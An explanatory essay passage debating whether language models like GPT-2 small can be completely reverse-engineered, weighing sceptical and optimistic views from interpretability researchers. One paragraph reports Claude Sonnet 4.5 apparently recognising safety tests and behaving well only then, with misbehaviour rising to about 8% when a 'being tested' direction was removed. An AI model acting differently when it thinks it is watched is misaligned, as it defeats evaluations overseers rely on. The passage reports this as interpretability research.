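
Because GPT-2 small is so small, it takes little compute to test an agent's explanation of a component by running the explanation in the component's place and measuring the model's loss. This test wouldn't show whether the explanation is intelligible, but it would catch many wrong ones. No one appears to have published an attempt to have agents explain all of GPT-2 small in this way, so years of slow human progress are a poor guide to what such an attempt would achieve.

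### An unusually messy model?

GPT-2 small may also be a bad example. Hayes and colleagues' programs had an average overlap with attention of 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and 79% in a Llama model with about 3 billion. Hayes and colleagues suggest that each head can have a narrower role in models with more heads. But the larger models might just have stronger attention sinks, which raise the overlap score.

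Cammarata reports a much bigger effect of architecture in InceptionV1, an image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With architecture changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99–100% were easy to interpret, while the model size and training data stayed the same. Some of GPT-2 small's design choices, such as dropout and the shared embedding table, could also make it harder to interpret.

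Other evidence suggests that larger models are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons, which are usually easy to interpret, make up a smaller share of the neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Larger models also have more abilities to explain. It is therefore unclear whether a typical part of a larger model is easier to understand, and even if it is, explaining the whole model could take far more work.

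A model built to be understood could have much simpler circuits than GPT-2 small. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares GPT-2 small's name circuit with circuits from newly trained sparse models, in which most connections are absent. The name circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, while the sparse circuits need only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The sparse circuits also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the ablated parts are set to their average values over all the training text instead of just the task's prompts.

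These circuits show that a language model can perform such tasks in a way people can follow, but not that GPT-2 small does. Gao acknowledges that building a new model makes the comparison harder, and that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. Gao proposes an interpretable GPT-1 as the next goal. The original GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, is about as large as GPT-2 small, so success would weaken the pessimistic argument considerably, even if most of GPT-2 small's weights stayed unexplained.

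### Do simple explanations exist?

Some sceptics would expect complete reverse engineering to fail even with better tools and cleaner models. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field wrongly assumes AI reasoning consists of specific processes a person can grasp. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. Because the overall behaviour of such systems comes from countless weak interactions, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons.

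Second, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, with its terabytes of weights, to a paragraph. If that were possible, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model instead. A shorter explanation would have to leave out edge cases, where the risks often are.

This is a good argument against a very short explanation, but a complete account could be long, and people could consult it one part at a time, as engineers do with the plans of an aircraft. GPT-2 small also offers mixed evidence about the supposed flaw. Its comparison of years depends on many neurons with partial roles, as critics would expect, but copy suppression in L10H7 follows a fairly simple rule. So people can understand some of the model's processes, but we don't know how much of the model such processes could explain.

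In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to this kind of scepticism by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists aren't discouraged from studying. If current approaches are inadequate, Potts sees that as a reason to look for better ones.

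Potts is right that experiments are much easier on a network, since researchers can record or change any activation in GPT-2 small and repeat the run exactly. But people designed only its architecture and training, not the values of its 124 million parameters. Biology is also an awkward precedent for complete reverse engineering, because biologists have learned a great deal without a complete account of any animal.

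### How much understanding is enough

Nanda's team largely agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott about the facts. The team thinks networks have some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that researchers have made little progress on. Near-complete reverse engineering seems far out of reach to them, partly because of superposition and self-repair, although they don't rule out success with more time and investment. But they are willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott think an explanation that misses edge cases is much less useful for safety.

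Nanda's main example is an investigation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared never to misbehave in certain safety tests, apparently because it could recognise them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, which they had found from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says that the ambition to understand models almost completely had been useless for this result. The written version says that the team is giving up, in a strictly technical sense.

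Gao thinks partial understanding is less reliable than full understanding, because a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao also thinks full understanding is more likely to help with future systems that differ from current ones. To measure progress, Gao proposes increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation can replace the real activations, and says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest ones. Nanda's team instead wants to judge ambitious work by its results on useful tasks, and doesn't know how useful it would be to reduce the approximation error without eliminating it.

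The choice between these standards also affects who will work on the gaps in GPT-2 small. Nanda's team considers the model too artificial and too far from current models to be a generally useful place to start. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding models. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that models don't write down. Those reasons would apply even if complete reverse engineering were possible, so this change is only weak evidence that it isn't.

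Experiments could settle whether larger models have clearer parts and whether automated explanations hold up on new text. They can't settle whether an explanation has to reach 99% of performance or whether a useful account of the main structure is enough, because that depends partly on what the explanation is for. A commenter under Gao's post points out that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that could make the answer wrong. That kind of guarantee requires dealing with the whole long tail, which isn't necessary for explaining why GPT-2 small usually chooses "Mary".
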